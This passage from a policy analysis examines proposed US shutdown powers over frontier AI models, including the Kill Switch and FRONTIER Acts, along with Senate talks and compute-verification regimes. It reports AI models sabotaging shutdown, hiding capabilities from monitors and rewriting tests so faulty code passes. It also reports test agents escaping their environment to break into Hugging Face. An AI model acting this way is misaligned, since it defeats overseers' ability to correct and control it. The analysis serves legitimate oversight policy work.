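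But control makes an agreement possible only if the government wants one, and the leaders of a project set up to win a race would have strong reasons to keep racing. The security benefit doesn't require a takeover either, because the government could help a private developer protect its weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favors a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, and argues that it would be more legitimate and less adversarial than a national project. Allies would at least know what the partnership was doing. China might still see it as a hostile bloc, although Belfield's plan ends with agreements with adversaries.

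No government has taken over a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence about how rivals would react. The response to the June order suggests they might react badly. A former French prime minister saw its 18-day restriction on access as power politics, and Beijing is unlikely to view a takeover more charitably.

### Limits that each side could check

American powers over American companies do not restrain Chinese laboratories. A lasting limit on both countries would require each to verify that the other was complying. Most proposals for verification rely on monitoring computing power, because large data centres are easier to find than secret research.

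Belfield suggests an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would develop common safeguards and monitor whether countries followed them. Under a separate agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without an approved system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. This would strongly encourage countries that depend on foreign chips to regulate, but would have less effect on countries that can make their own. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, much longer than the months that separate rivals.

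Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a stricter regime that would work as follows:

1. Governments prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computing power.
2. They move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.
3. They track new chips from the factory, so that only those data centres receive them.
4. They restrict research that would let people train dangerous models with less computing power.
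5. Each country lets the others verify all of this.

People could still use existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. Checking compliance would be hardest at military sites, where governments may refuse to admit inspectors even if they are complying.

Official contacts between the United States and China have not limited AI training or provided for inspections. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Among allies, the German Marshall Fund paper recommends a coalition of like-minded countries with common rules on access and safety, and it reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked G7 leaders for something similar in June. Such a coalition could prevent another dispute like the one over Fable 5, but it would leave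 out China, which has the strongest competing laboratories.

### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may lose the practical ability to impose such limits before they decide they want them. Chips are spreading to more places, and some are smuggled, leaving no official record. Developers also keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power, and estimates of that improvement range from 3 to 60 times a year. If a training run needs 30,000 chips today, an equally capable model might need 10,000 next year at the low estimate, or 500 at the high one. Inspectors could probably find 10,000 chips in one place, but 500 would be much easier to hide.

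The other danger is the model itself. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a customer can run the finished model on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett warns that a developer may be unable to prove to another country that no copy of its weights survives, even if it never publishes them and later deletes them.

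By Barnett's reasoning, the best time to stop a catastrophically dangerous model is before it is trained. This is awkward for anyone who plans to act on a top-tier finding, because the developer reports that finding after the model exists.

One objection is that the most capable models will probably always need the most computing power, so governments could go on limiting them even as older models become cheap to copy. That would preserve some control, but a model that could help destroy a power grid would still be dangerous after a better one appeared. The timing is also uncertain because estimates of progress differ widely, and a regime that restricted research would do serious harm if the danger turned out to be small.

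Barnett admits that nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return arrives, and so recommends acting early. The easiest precaution is probably to track the best chips, since only a few factories make them. Tracking them would not stop anyone from training a model today, and it would be far harder to start after the chips had spread.

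## What new powers have been proposed?

Two House bills would give federal officials explicit power to shut down or restrict an AI model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Department halt training and internal use, which no existing statute clearly allows. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security act once a model is already out of control. Three senators are negotiating a power to block unsafe releases. Congress had passed none of these by early December 2026, and President Trump opposes new controls.

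| Question | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Senate talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A judgement that a model is unsafe to release |
| Who holds it? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA | The Commerce Secretary | The government, but negotiators disagreed in September over who would run the tests |
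| Does it cover internal use? | Unclear | Yes, and training too | Not in the reported terms |
| How fast does it work? | As soon as officials determine that an incident has occurred | As soon as the company receives the order | Before release |
| How can a company appeal? | To the department within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | At a departmental hearing, then in a federal district court after a final order | In federal court |
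| What is the largest fine for defying an order? | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | Not public |

### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users and shut it down. These developers would have 15 days to report a "covered incident".

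Four kinds of event count as covered incidents:

- A model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

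The last definition is very broad: a coding agent that rewrites a test so its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The department's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a shutdown in a case like that. But the order would have no expiry date, so a company would have to persuade the department or a court to lift it.

The bill is less clear about which models it covers. A company qualifies if it offers the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The model must also have used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties. On a strict reading, the bill would not cover even a released model until the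 year after it had earned the required $500 million.

The bill could also be read more broadly, so that a company qualifies through its existing products and the department can then act on any sufficiently expensive model the company runs, including an unreleased one. CISA could settle much of this by rule, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. The bill does not give CISA the power to update the definition of an incident.

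"We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu told CNBC about the bill, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), on his House website. He also said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Emergency orders from the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have overridden state rules on frontier AI for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework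 for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the draft as a bill. They replaced it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which has a narrower override. The new bill also cut the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

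Under the emergency power in Section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover everything the company does with the model or only certain users, purposes or safeguards. Officials could, for example, let a developer's security team keep studying a model while barring other employees from it.

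The trigger is an "imminent" catastrophic risk, defined broadly as one that is "present or impending". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's, with the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary could therefore argue that the risk is present as soon as the dangerous model is in use, even if no attack is about to happen. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require a more immediate threat.

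An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs or weights, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

The bill would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". Its assessors could see unredacted material at any time. If they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

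### The Senate talks

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would let the federal government block the release of certain AI models. It would also override state AI laws and impose a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms, which Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others in September. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

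The senators do not appear to have published a bill text since then, so the proposal could change a lot. Cruz said his work with the other two addresses biological and nuclear threats. If the final bill covered only those threats, officials could not use it against a model like Astra, whose Critical rating was for cybersecurity. A power limited to releases would also not cover a developer's internal use of a model.

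Other members have proposed testing and reporting duties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run a programme that tests advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about "any dangerous capabilities", security breaches or safety incidents, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Lieu's website. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, it would require developers to report a dangerous capability even if nothing had gone wrong.

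### A pause for everyone

Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His bill has been in committee since September. Under a general pause, officials would not need to find that a particular model was dangerous, so no company could avoid the pause by delaying a test or disputing a result. The pause would also stop harmless research.

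The usual objection to a moratorium is that China would continue developing AI. Speaker Mike Johnson ruled one out in September "because then we will lose our edge to China". Dario Amodei of Anthropic partly agrees. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that he would be open to a verifiable, "truly global" pause but thinks one that includes China is unlikely. He would rather slow China down through chip controls and better security, so that democracies have room to regulate their own pace.

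### What are the chances?

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in September Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. That is a fair description of its power over exports, but not of its power over a model that stays inside the company.

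The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The committee does not appear to have voted. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, although Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

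Democrats will then control both chambers. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November, so he will help set the agenda. He is drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal standard and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast found no accompanying bill text. Moran and two Democrats are forming a House caucus on AI safety.

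Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to pass any of these proposals over a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason for Congress to settle on light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. A shutdown power confined to emergencies might fit that description better than a licensing system. But Trump has objected to guardrails in general, so a narrow bill may not satisfy him either.

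### What the developers ask for

Amodei wants more than an emergency power. His plan would let the government block an unsafe model before deployment, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. Independent auditors would first test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the rules would tighten as models improved. Fines would depend on a company's revenue. That would solve one problem with the House bills, whose fixed daily fines will matter less to developers as they grow.

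OpenAI had already asked Congress for mandatory requirements and shared standards for slowing development. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

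The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text and is calculated from its average prediction error. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words. More capable models generally have lower perplexity. A laboratory can measure perplexity during training, so a limit could take effect before the model is finished, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities mostly come too late for that.

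Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the limit to push laboratories towards more trial-and-error reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem for anyone worried about hacking, because two models could predict text equally well but differ greatly in what they can do with tools. Officials might still be able to use perplexity as an early warning of when to start testing.

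The limits would begin as an agreement between companies, which might need protection from antitrust law to make it. Unless Congress wrote the limits into law, a company could leave the agreement if it fell behind.

### Whose threshold should count?

Neither House bill makes a developer's top tier the trigger for an order, though there are arguments for doing so. A developer knows its models better than anyone else and can revise a definition within weeks when a new danger appears. OpenAI's definition of Critical also describes particular hacking abilities, while the FRONTIER Act relies on deaths and dollar losses, which nobody can observe before a disaster.

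A company that expected its own label to bring a stop order would have good reason to avoid that label. OpenAI could have defended a rating of High for Astra, and it might have chosen that rating if Critical had meant handing the decision to the Commerce Department. It could also have rewritten its definition of Critical. A threshold set by the government removes this incentive, but officials then need their own evidence that a model has crossed it.

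A law could combine the two by having a developer's finding trigger a duty to tell the government and an official finding trigger the order. The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards this. Developers would still write their own thresholds, but a new Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for their frameworks.

### Licences or emergency orders?

Amodei's plan and the measures under discussion in the Senate would let officials act before a model is released, whereas the House bills rely on orders issued in an emergency. Checking before release makes most sense for irreversible mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a model that can break into hardened systems. If the developer must come to officials first, they also don't have to discover the danger themselves.

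In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its tests on time. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

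An emergency power costs less to run and leaves most models alone. This answers much of the complaint that regulation would hold back innovation, since a company whose models work safely would mainly have to maintain an off switch. Supporters of Lieu's bill, the Kill Switch Act, point out that no law now guarantees that a developer can switch its own system off. Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars. The comparison is a little generous, because carmakers run crash tests before selling a car, while the bill would let officials act only after something had gone wrong.

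### How soon could a judge step in?

The House bills make nearly opposite choices about courts. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force meanwhile, but the company could apparently go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not require officials to give the company their evidence.

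The FRONTIER Act gives a company more rights at the department but fewer in court. Before issuing an initial, provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but may skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts up to 45 days. A company that requests a hearing within ten days of receiving it must get a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the company may see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

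No judge may suspend the provisional order before the Secretary issues a final one, unless the company claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. The district court could set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

Forty-five days is a long time to bar judges from reviewing an order, given that the June controls on Anthropic's models did a great deal of damage in 18 days. Supporters could reply that a judge who wrongly suspends an order may release something that nobody can recall, and that courts have let inspectors close dangerous mines before a hearing. Those arguments justify acting before a hearing, but they are weaker reasons to bar a judge from looking at the evidence in the fifth week.

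### Could officials play favourites?

The power to stop one company's model could be used to favor its rivals, and the Commerce Secretary, who would hold that power, serves at the president's pleasure. The FRONTIER Act addresses this risk mostly by requiring documentation that Lutnick's letter to Anthropic lacked. Each order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The Secretary must send it to Congress within three days, publish final orders with redactions, and lift an order once the company meets its conditions. Trahan argues that this would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security agencies.

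The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed it. This would probably stop officials from using export controls to restrict models in an emergency, as they did in June. But officials could cite another ground, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the model, and a court would then have to decide their real reason. The clause would also do little about informal pressure, since it makes unauthorised actions unenforceable and requests already are.

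Two other gaps seem easier to close. The bill does not require publication of provisional orders, even though these are the orders courts mostly cannot review. It also lets an order distinguish between "particular persons or categories of persons", which helps protect defenders' access but would also let officials choose which customers get a powerful model. Requiring similar treatment for similar models, with written reasons for any difference, would help prevent favoritism among both companies and customers. The Kill Switch Act has even fewer protections. It requires officials to report each order to Congress but sets no deadline.

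Companies can also sway regulation in their own favour. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, says technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass those laws. The FRONTIER Act would impose conflict-of-interest rules on the independent assessors, but each developer would still hire its own assessor. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier laboratories. This would shift influence from the companies to the administration.

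### Astra under the two bills

If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force in August 2026, an outside assessor would have had access to OpenAI's evidence when the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If the assessor had found an imminent catastrophic risk that day, the Commerce Secretary would have known about it by 10 August. A provisional order served then could have lasted until 24 September, three weeks after Astra's actual release.

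The Secretary might well have decided against one. The bill's definition concerns the risk that a model will actually contribute to a disaster, so safeguards count, whereas OpenAI's Critical rating does not take them into account. OpenAI had also stopped the work that did not meet its new controls, and the administration reviewed Astra without objecting publicly. The release might have gone ahead on the same day, but there would have been an outside opinion on the safeguards, and an official would have had the power to refuse the release.

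The bill would have made more difference in the case of the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. The bill lists loss of control as a reportable incident, with no exception for tests. If the 72-hour reporting period had started when OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, the company would have had to report by 30 June, three weeks before it told the public. The Secretary could then have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation, which the company allowed to continue.

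The Kill Switch Act would not have applied to Astra before its release, because a Critical rating is a test result and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The same exclusion covers the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, in which Astra attacked outside targets. Astra also earned nothing in 2025, so on the strict reading of the bill, Homeland Security could not have acted on it even after the release.

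The bill might not cover the break-in that prompted it, because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, the incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. That is a good argument, but Lieu and Moran could add a sentence saying that testing ends once an agent leaves the test environment, so that officials wouldn't have to make it.
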